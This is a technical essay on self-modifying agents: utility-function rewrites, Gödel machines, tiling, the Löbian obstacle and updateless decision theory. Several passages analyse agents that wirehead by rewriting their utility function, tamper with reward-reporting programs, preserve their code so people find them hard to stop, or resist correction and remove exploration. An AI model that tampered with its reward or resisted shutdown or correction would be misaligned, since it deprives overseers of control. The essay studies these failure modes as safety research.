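Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t, so that u₁ is the one it starts with, and let hₜ be the history after t steps. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, each of which maximises the expected value of a sum.

| Agent | What it adds up | What it expects to choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … | Its present policy |
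| Ignorant | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | Its present policy |
| Realistic | u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … | Whatever policy it has installed by then |

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The other two agents use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewrite will change its future actions.

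Suppose the greenhouse controller runs for three days, with no discounting. Its original utility function assigns 0.8 to a day on which it waters and 0 to a day on which it does nothing. It plans to water every day. It can also add a command to one day's action, replacing its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every history. After that, all its options tie, and it breaks ties by doing nothing.

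| When it gives the command | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Day 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Day 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Day 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

If the controller gives the command on day 1, the hedonistic value is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because the new function already applies on the first day. The ignorant value is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4, because the controller assumes it will keep watering. The realistic value is 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8, which is what the plan achieves under the original function.

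Only the realistic values reflect the controller's behaviour. Giving the command on day 3 raises the hedonistic value from 2.4 to 2.6, even though it doesn't change what the controller does, since there is no fourth day. The ignorant value is the same whether the controller waters every day or stops after the first.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, installing a utility function that always returns 1 at every step is an optimal policy after any history, because it reaches the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). This remains true if the agent foresees how its behaviour will change, since the new function also assigns 1 to that behaviour. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, after which it can have maximum utility without winning another game.

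*Universal agents and utility functions*, a forum post on the same problem, describes another possible agent, which looks back from the end and judges by the utility function it has then. If the greenhouse controller judged all three days this way, a command on day 3 would be enough to score 3.

An agent that has installed the constant 1 as its utility function may still want to keep running so that it can go on collecting utility. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, reach a similar result for an agent that can set its own reward signal. In a simple case where the only threat is that its code is replaced by a program that collects no reward, the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Everitt and colleagues consider such a survival agent the worst outcome of hedonistic self-modification, because people might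 find it hard to stop. They add that the self-modified agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

The theorem about ignorant agents is that their choice of successor never changes the value they expect. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore leave itself unchanged or install a terrible successor, depending only on how it breaks ties.

Suppose a realistic agent's first policy has the highest realistic value. Then, whatever the agent observes, its current policy chooses an action that is as good by the original utility function as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by induction over time steps. If the current policy chooses well, it can't install a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation, because installing the first policy instead would do better after that observation and at least as well after all the others.

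This partly supports the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future versions pursue it too. But the theorem is about behaviour, and a system can keep its behaviour while changing its goal. If the greenhouse controller broke ties by watering, it could replace its utility function with the constant 1 on day 1 and lose nothing by its original standard, because it would still do everything its original goal required.

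The theorem also does not constrain what the agent's later policies would do in situations that its own choices have ruled out. For example, a controller that always waters on day 1 might install a policy that would flood the greenhouse if day 1 had passed without watering.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations. The realistic chess player won't replace its utility function, because its successor would play worse. But its utility comes from the rewards that the game's program reports, so it might alter that program to report a win after every move. Its preferences would be stable but not what the designers wanted.

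### Earlier models of self-modification

An older design, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself only when it can prove that a change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer with two programs, one that deals with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the machine's utility function and its initial code. It looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

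expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of leaving the present code running

The machine switches as soon as it finds such a pair. The new code may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

The present code keeps searching if it is left running, so the right-hand side already accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later. A modest improvement passes the test only if making it now is better than waiting. The left-hand side likewise accounts for any later changes the new code would make. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal.

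The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it compares a rewrite only with what this machine would otherwise have done. The machine may never find a rewrite. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove, and a machine with limited time has to ignore many more. It doesn't have to calculate exact utilities, though. To approve a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, for example, it may only need to prove that the time saved is worth more than the time the change takes.

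The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one. In this respect it resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. A Gödel machine in the greenhouse would turn down the constant 1 on day 1 because it could not prove that switching, worth 0.8 under its current function, is better than not switching, worth 2.4.

Requiring proofs causes trouble when the successor also reasons by proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain that a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent and may then approve obviously bad rewrites, while one with too little can't approve even obviously good ones.

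*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) considers an agent that always finds the best option, without relying on proofs. After each history, the agent chooses a world action and a next policy, judging the results by its current utility function. Hibbard proved that this agent always chooses its current policy again. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if that policy did better after some observation. This is impossible because the current policy already picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every observation.

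The proposition assumes that the agent breaks ties by rewriting itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thinks this rule is reasonable because a rewrite takes effort. But Everitt and colleagues point out that, under this rule, the proposition also holds for ignorant agents. In the greenhouse table, all four plans have an ignorant value of 2.4, so an ignorant controller with Hibbard's rule would never give the command, even though it doesn't know what the command would do. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

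The proposition also seems to imply that an agent would never improve its beliefs, because an agent that uses its present beliefs to forecast the results of adopting different ones will never expect to gain by the change. Hibbard replies that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, and that the model already includes this. The agent evaluates a change to its utility function, by contrast, by looking forward. In the model, evidence can therefore correct beliefs but not utilities. Dai noticed the same difference between beliefs and values in people, but here it comes from the way the model is set up.

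Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, asked whether various agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. They introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward for turning itself into a program that always takes the same default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility should accept, because no other option gives as much reward. But if the agent is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer correct the mistake.

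Nobody can make exactly this offer in Everitt and colleagues' model, because the environment doesn't respond to the agent's code. The environment could reward an agent for always taking the default action, but the agent could do that without rewriting itself.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Hibbard's proposition and the theorem about realistic agents both assume that the agent always finds the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to study agents with four kinds of imperfection. They calculated how much of the remaining value such an agent could fail to collect from a given step onward. The examples in the table use a correct discount factor of 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10.

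| Imperfection | Example | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't always choose the best action | Its first choice is within 0.1 of the best | 0.1 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 45 |
| Its utility function is inaccurate | Each step's utility is off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 at any step |
| Its beliefs are inaccurate | Its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at any step |
| It is too impatient | It uses a discount factor of 0.5 | 8 at any step |

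Only the first kind of imperfection can do more damage as time goes on. For example, suppose a controller gets a utility of 1 for every step on which it waters and 0 otherwise. It changes its policy each time it acts, so π₁ installs π₂, π₂ installs π₃, and so on. The first 44 policies water, and all later ones do nothing.

At step 1, the missing water is so far in the future that its loss is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so π₁ counts as within 0.1 of the best. The loss is worth about 0.98 by step 23, 9 at step 44, and 10 at step 45, which is everything the controller could have had from then on.

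The general limit follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the agent will lose an amount δ from step *t* onwards, as judged at step *t*. Seen from step 1, that loss is worth γ^(*t*−1) × δ. If the agent's first choice is within ε of the best, this can't be more than ε. Since no agent can lose more than the highest possible total, its loss at step *t* is at most

min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

When γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 1.02 at step 23 and 9.28 at step 44, so the controller that stops watering comes close to it. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can always come within a factor of γ of the limit. The decline is faster when the agent discounts more heavily. If γ is ½ and the first choice is still within 1% of the highest possible total, the controller can stop watering after step 7.

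The limit applies to the loss averaged over everything the agent might observe, so the loss after any one observation can be much larger. For example, a controller could install a policy that does nothing useful after a certain reading, and the expected loss would stay below ε as long as that reading was rare enough.

Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later steps really matter less, the controller that stops watering has lost only about 1% of the total. But designers may discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case they care about step 45 as much as step 1, and a controller that looked nearly perfect when they switched it on has become useless.

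A controller could also water for 44 steps and then stop without rewriting anything, because "water for 44 steps, then stop" is an ordinary fixed policy. Tětek and colleagues compare self-modifying agents with agents whose choices stay within ε of the best after every history, as would those of an agent that always uses the same slightly unreliable method of choosing. An agent that can rewrite itself can replace that method, so π₁ can be within 0.1 of the best at step 1 even though π₄₅ is not close to the best at step 45.

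The other three imperfections don't build up in this way. For example, if an agent has an inaccurate utility function but always finds the best option by that function, it will install only successors that are also best by it. Every successor inherits the original error without adding to it.

An error that doesn't grow may still be large. Suppose an agent can get either a utility of 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of ½, both options are worth 1, so it may take the first. With the correct factor of 0.9, the first is worth 1 and the second 9. An agent that takes the first therefore loses 8 because it discounts the future too heavily, even if it never rewrites itself.

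The limit for inaccurate beliefs assumes that the errors stay small after every possible history, so it does not cover an agent that is badly wrong about what will happen after one particular action.

These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect agent will decline this far. They studied worst cases to learn whether anyone could guarantee how a powerful agent will behave. They also assume that an agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it.

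Setting ε to 0 gives back the theorem about realistic agents, though according to Tětek and colleagues it holds with probability 1 rather than with certainty. An agent that gives some observation a probability of zero expects to lose nothing by installing a policy that responds badly to that observation. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability.

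### What a ranking of behaviour leaves out

Everitt and colleagues prove that every self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some fixed policy that chooses only world actions. To find the fixed policy, one follows the rewrites through each possible series of observations and records the world action the agent takes at each step. A controller that gives the command on day 1 corresponds to "water on day 1, then do nothing". A controller that never gives it and one that gives it on day 3 both correspond to "water every day".

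An agent that ranks its options by what it will do is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, as long as its actions are the same. It can start by ranking the fixed policies, then give each self-modifying policy the same rank as the fixed policy that produces the same actions.

The realistic agent gets this ranking from ordinary state-based preferences. Its utility function over histories and its beliefs about what its actions will lead to are enough to keep its behaviour stable, without a further preference about which policy to have. This counts against the idea that an agent able to rewrite itself can be stable only if it has basic preferences over policies.

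Someone who thinks the policy ranking is basic can describe the same agent without mentioning its utility function. But a complete and transitive ranking isn't enough for stability. The hedonistic controller also has such a ranking of its four plans, and it ranks giving the command on day 1 highest. The realistic controller differs because it uses its current preferences to judge everything that comes later, including its successors' actions.

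Designers may not want an agent to be this stable. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about their wishes, the agent will want to rewrite itself to keep the function as it is. If they made it occasionally try unfamiliar actions in case some turn out to be better, it may remove that feature too, because such experiments usually lower expected utility by its current beliefs. Everitt and colleagues list all three as problems with realistic agents.

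One of the model's two assumptions that support the equivalence between rewriting and not rewriting is that computation is free and unlimited. The agent knows exactly what each rewrite would do and finds the best option instantly. Everitt and colleagues see faster code as a good reason not to punish all self-modification, but in their model a faster program that carries out the same policy is worth no more than a slow one. A Gödel machine can distinguish between the two programs because its utility function can include the amount of computation used.

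Limits on computation can even make rewriting necessary. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the agent has fixed memory and a fixed number of computing steps to choose each action and its next policy. The policy receives only the latest observation, so the agent has to write anything it wants to remember into the code of its next policy. A greenhouse controller that never changed its code would respond to a given reading the same way after a month of sensor failures as on its first day. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself to remember, because its policy receives the whole history.

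The model also assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's world actions. This rules out Newcomb's predictor, who examines the agent's code before filling the boxes, and so removes the causal decision theorist's reason to rewrite herself before the examination.

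## Which agents want to rewrite themselves and which stay as they are

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has no reason to change its behaviour, because it judges the future the same way at every step and nothing in its environment responds to its code. If either condition fails, an agent may prefer one plan today and foresee that it will prefer another when the time comes to act. Economists and philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency. It gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself so that its later self will follow today's plan.

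Suppose a gardener counts anything in the future at half its value. On Friday she could mend the greenhouse roof, which would take 6 units of effort and save her 10 units of trouble the following week. On Wednesday the effort and the savings are both in the future, so the repair is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2, and she plans to do it. On Friday the effort counts in full, so the repair is worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1, and she no longer wants to do it.

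### Four responses to a change of mind

A naive agent does whatever looks best at each moment and assumes its later selves will follow its plans. The naive gardener buys the roofing materials on Wednesday and leaves them in the shed on Friday.

A sophisticated agent, which the economist Robert Strotz described in the 1950s, predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. The sophisticated gardener knows on Wednesday that she will lose interest. She might promise to pay a friend 2 units if the roof is still broken on Friday night, so that mending it will be better for her than paying. If she can't make such an arrangement, she doesn't buy the materials.

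A resolute agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, sticks to a plan it made earlier even if it would now choose differently, while an updateless agent needs no earlier plan.

The gardener's values change between Wednesday and Friday, while her beliefs stay the same. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent wants money as much after the toss as before, but its beliefs about the coin have changed. The four responses apply to both cases in the same way.

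| Response | Before the toss | When Omega asks for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay | Refuses |
| Sophisticated | Expects to refuse, so binds itself if it can | Pays only if it is bound |
| Resolute | Plans to pay | Pays, provided it made the plan |
| Updateless | Needs no plan | Pays |

An updateful agent that hears about the game before the toss should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a rewrite that makes it pay, as long as Omega's prediction takes the rewrite into account. That is how much more an agent that pays gets on average. Once the coin has landed on the losing side, the agent would spend nothing on the rewrite. If it had bound itself with a contract before the toss, it would now look for a way out. A rewrite can be a stronger commitment because it can also remove the wish to escape.

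Threats also give agents a reason to make commitments. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, gives the example of nuclear deterrence. Retaliating leaves the agent worse off and doesn't undo the attack, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory won't retaliate after an attack. An enemy who knows this has less to fear, so the agent would like to commit to retaliating beforehand.

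### Two predictors and one rewrite

For a causal decision theorist, the time of a rewrite determines which predictions the rewrite can affect. Suppose a program follows causal decision theory and will play Newcomb's problem twice this afternoon, against different predictors. One predictor scans the program's code at 9 a.m. and the other at 11 a.m. Each fills her opaque box or leaves it empty right after her scan, and each is right 99% of the time. The program first learns about this at 10 a.m., when it has a chance to rewrite itself.

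A rewrite at ten can affect the eleven o'clock scan, so in that game taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The nine o'clock scan has already happened, and the program thinks that predictor probably expected it to take both boxes. It puts the chance of a full box there at 1% whatever it rewrites, so taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The program therefore rewrites itself to take one box from the later predictor and both from the earlier one.

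The table shows how a causal decision theorist would value each policy at different times. By noon both scans are over, and a program that hasn't rewritten itself puts the chance of a full box at 1% in each game.

| Policy | Value at eight | Value at ten | Value at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box in both games | $1,980,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| One box from the eleven o'clock predictor only | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $21,000 |
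| One box from the nine o'clock predictor only | $1,001,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Both boxes in both games | $22,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The best policy is different each time, even though the program has the same goal and always compares complete policies. An updateless agent would use the eight o'clock figures all day, because its supposition rule lets both predictions vary with its policy. As with the transparent boxes, ranking policies instead of actions doesn't determine how many boxes to take, and for a causal decision theorist the answer also depends on the time.

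After the rewrite, the program no longer follows causal decision theory. In one game that afternoon, it will leave $1,000 behind even though the boxes are already full or empty. It behaves like an agent that always judges its choices from the standpoint of ten o'clock, and from there it has no reason to rewrite itself again. An identical program that heard the news at eight would settle permanently on a different policy.

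*Understanding Trust* counts this against causal decision theory, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares did.

### Why proofs are not enough for trust

An agent may be satisfied with its decision rule and still want to change a successor whose judgement it doesn't trust. *Understanding Trust* defines an agent at one moment as trusting an agent at another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves. The definition also covers trust between people and AI systems, so an AI that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere when they decided to shut it down.

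Early work on tiling studied agents that act only on proofs. Suppose a greenhouse controller opens its valve only if it can prove, in a formal theory, that this won't flood the bed. It wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because working them all out in advance would defeat the purpose of having a faster one. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the term "Vingean principle" for the idea that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do and has to rely on general facts about it.

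The controller therefore needs a general argument: the successor will open the valve only if T proves that doing so is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whenever the successor opens the valve, doing so will be safe. The second step is a problem because, as the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add "φ is false" to T, the enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" can't produce a contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

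If T could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T would prove every statement, including "opening the valve is safe" when the bed is already full of water. A controller with a consistent theory therefore can't approve an equally strong successor by this argument. It could approve a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor could approve only a successor with an even weaker theory. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

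Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is only 99.9% confident in its successor's conclusions doesn't need the step that caused the problem. Armstrong didn't prove that such an agent would trust its successors.

### Tiling for updateless agents

*Understanding Trust* (2025) gives theorems of that kind for updateless decision theory. In its model, an agent can take ordinary actions or rewrite itself. A rewrite forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. Each rewrite has a look-alike that appears the same from outside but doesn't change the agent's code. For example, a robot could modify its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The effective version of a policy replaces each rewrite with its look-alike and writes the forced responses directly into the policy.

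For UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, one assumption is enough to prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewrites. The assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. A policy that includes rewrites therefore has the same expected utility as its effective version, which contains none.

This resembles Everitt and colleagues' finding that every self-modifying policy has the same value as some fixed one. But Policy Fairness allows the environment to respond to what the agent would do, so Omega and Newcomb's predictor both count as fair. It rules out an environment that punishes an agent for being written in C++. The theorem needs an assumption like this because an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for staying as they are.

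Demski and his co-authors find this result unsatisfying. UDT1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another, and no realistic agent could do the calculation. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, which they call UDT1.0. It chooses a response to one observation at a time.

UDT1.0 can have a good reason to rewrite itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then presses again after being told that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *g*, pressing green is worth 10*g* dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*) dollars, so it presses red whenever *g* is below 1/3. Rewriting itself to press green now and again next time is worth $10.

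The second theorem rules out such traps by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions looks at least as good too. It follows that UDT1.0 never strictly prefers a rewrite. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good. The main theorem instead makes five assumptions and lets the agent reason about its own decision procedure.

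| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't another rewrite |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite is worth as much as its look-alike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent knows only that its later action belongs to the best pair of actions, it expects at least the value of that pair |
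| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, though it need not know which actions result |

Suppose a controller decides on Monday whether to heat a greenhouse and on Tuesday whether to water it. Doing both is worth 10, heating alone 4, watering alone 5, and doing neither 6. On Monday the controller could heat the greenhouse and rewrite itself so that it has to water on Tuesday.

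Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this rewrite is worth 10, the same as heating on Monday when the controller is going to water anyway. Heating and watering is the best pair of actions, so no rewrite can be worth more. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the controller can expect 10 without a rewrite, as long as its Tuesday action belongs to the best pair. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure imply that the controller knows it will. Heating without a rewrite is therefore also worth 10, so the controller gains nothing by rewriting itself.

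If the controller instead estimated a 20% chance that it would fail to water, heating alone would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and the rewrite would gain 1.2.

The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle, because it doesn't require the agent to know what it will do later. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent with limited computing power will often be wrong about this.

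A follow-up by a mathematics PhD student who writes as Ed, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, shows that if an agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The controller that doubted itself undervalued its later choice by 1.2 and preferred a rewrite by the same amount, the most this result allows.

The follow-up then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision many times and learns from the results. Under further conditions, the average size of its preference for rewriting falls to zero. One set of conditions restricts how its choices in different situations can depend on each other. Another requires it to keep trying every combination of actions, less and less often, in an environment where average payoffs don't drift. Even with an average of zero, the agent could still strongly prefer a rewrite on rare occasions, and a single rewrite might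 be enough to change it for good. The results also still apply only to rewrites that each force a single response.

Demski has also been trying to improve the theorems by letting instances of an updateless agent communicate with each other, as Scott Garrabrant suggested, but the first proof sketch turned out to be wrong (abramdemski, 2025, *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*). In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, but warns that researchers might solve this whole area without learning much about when people can trust an AI.

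### A stable agent with a bad prior

These theorems don't require the agent's prior to be sensible. An updateless agent could have no wish to rewrite itself and still choose actions for their results in possibilities that it has every reason to dismiss.

In the Lizard World example from Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to a world whose lizards reward anyone with a policy of refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is worth more than the $4,950 that paying Omega gains on average, the agent refuses to pay. The lizards resemble No-mega, but Demski is concerned with how they affect learning. Even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, the agent refuses, because it still judges its policy by the original 50–50 prior. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, and a broad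 prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week with the same request, based on the original coin toss. Each $100 payment looks as good as the first when judged from before the toss, so the agent pays forever. After ten years it has paid about $52,000 for the sake of a world it has known since the first week isn't real. If Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, the agent pays for the sake of a world that is mathematically impossible.

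An updateless agent doesn't always ignore evidence in this way. *Understanding Trust* describes a mugging in which the agent loses $10 on heads or may win $100 on tails. Omega picks the coin's bias uniformly at random and shows the agent some practice tosses before the deciding one. Suppose that, on tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. After nine heads in a row, the estimate is exactly 10/11, and after ten the agent should refuse.

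Suppose Omega instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, and pays out with the overall probability that the agent would have given up the $10. The agent should then ignore the practice tosses and always pay. So the updateless agent takes evidence into account exactly when Omega does. Ideally, it would treat the results of its own calculations the same way, so that a bad prior would do less harm.

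Nobody yet knows how to achieve this. Sensor readings are definite observations, but an agent also changes its beliefs by thinking for longer, and a list of sensor readings doesn't record those changes. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but a description of that state is much longer than any statement the agent currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has developed a version of logical induction that handles this size problem. Other problems remain, such as how to reason sensibly about what would follow from each policy.

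### How early to choose

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives a cruder solution, in which the agent chooses its policy at an early stage of logical induction. If Omega bases a mugging on a digit of π, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to calculate at that stage.

An agent that chooses earlier pays in more cases but relies on cruder beliefs. Demski regards this as a real trade-off and offers no principled way to pick the moment. The choice has to come after the agent's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it should ignore.

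Ignorance is easiest to justify when the agent itself gains from it. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can think for longer than the predictor and calculate what the predictor has put in the opaque box. If the agent makes this calculation before choosing, it takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box almost empty. An agent that chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice can decide to take only the opaque box and find it full.

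An agent that chooses early in Agent Simulates Predictor ends up richer in the world it is actually in. An agent that pays in the counterfactual mugging helps only a possible self that it no longer believes exists. One could therefore accept early choice in the first problem and reject it in the second.

Choosing early doesn't help in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and it occasionally takes a random action to see what happens. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses at random, but not if it crosses deliberately. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only at random, so crossing would lead to an explosion. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, then it does". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so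 it never crosses deliberately.

Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this. The early stage has to grow for the agent's choices to improve, and eventually it is long enough for the agent to find the proof.

Demski expects that one could prove some form of stability, meaning that the agent would keep its early policy, because a policy can look up what another policy would do and copy it. But the original choice would be final. He would prefer an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace itself, and he thinks this method is unlikely to produce one.

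### Revising the prior without fully updating

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which an agent can change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence. There are several ways to decide which changes to allow.

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin allow an agent to change its policy when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her and who moves first. If he drives straight on, Alice can swerve and lose 1, or drive on too and crash, losing 10. If he swerves, she drives on and loses nothing. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice will never swerve, so never swerving is her best policy against him.

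Then the predictor drives straight at her, and Alice realizes for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its policy and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is one half, never swerving has an expected loss of 5 and swerving has a loss of 1, so Alice swerves.

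Alice is still updateless, because she revises her prior only to make room for the new possibility. If she decides that its starting probability should have been 5%, never swerving has an expected loss of only 0.5. She therefore drives on and crashes, even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen this and swerved.

A normal predictor can also exploit an open-minded agent. If he foresees that driving straight on will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he will drive straight on, and she will lose 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They would rather accept some exploitation than have the agent follow a policy it now thinks was a mistake.

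Open-minded agents may therefore want to rewrite themselves as closed-minded ones. Macé and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: keeping an open mind takes more computation, it might lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or others might respond differently to a closed mind. The last reason applies in the game of Chicken, where a driver who can't change her mind is harder to pressure into swerving. Macé and colleagues worry that such rivalry could lead early AI systems to commit themselves before thinking carefully.

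Demski's 2024 essay applies the idea to ordinary learning. Under his Eventual Learning rule, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. If the agent uses its beliefs from a year ago and Omega keeps returning with the same coin toss, the agent pays for a year, about $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because last year's beliefs don't include this week's toss.

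An imaginary critic in the essay objects that this agent isn't stable. Before the toss, paying forever looks better than paying for a year, so an agent that foresees its own learning has a motive to remove that learning. Demski replied that nobody had proved that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself either, and that one with a broad prior would probably do so out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* has since supplied such proofs. But its main theorem requires the agent to judge its later choices accurately, which an agent with a poor prior may well not do, so much of Demski's reply still holds.

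Demski also argues that people don't know exactly what their own priors are. Suppose designers want an AI to use humanity's prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. The AI could find out which is right, but if it is updateless about the question, it may follow a policy that is disastrous according to the right one, so the designers would want it to learn. Since people are also still working out which prior to use, Demski thinks they should let their own standpoint change too. This argument assumes that people can be wrong about their priors, so it is compatible with reading priors as caring weights only if people can be wrong about what they care about.

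A reader of the essay proposed a different boundary, where the agent stays updateless about physical events but learns about logic. It could keep paying when Omega uses a coin, but would eventually stop when Omega uses a digit of π. The reader expects this approach to imply something like Eventual Learning but hasn't yet proved it.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (2025), a later essay by Demski, turns the compromise into a definite rule. Suppose designers know that humanity values either puppies or rainbows and consider each equally likely. Their AI will discover which one it is within seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

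If people care only about their own universe, the updateless policy is to make whatever they turn out to value. This is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But people might also care about what the AI would have done in the universe where they had the other values, which would change these figures.

| What the AI makes | Worth if people value rainbows | Worth if people value puppies | Average |
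|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Whatever people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI now always makes rainbows, because they are slightly easier to provide. If people value puppies, it knows this but still makes rainbows.

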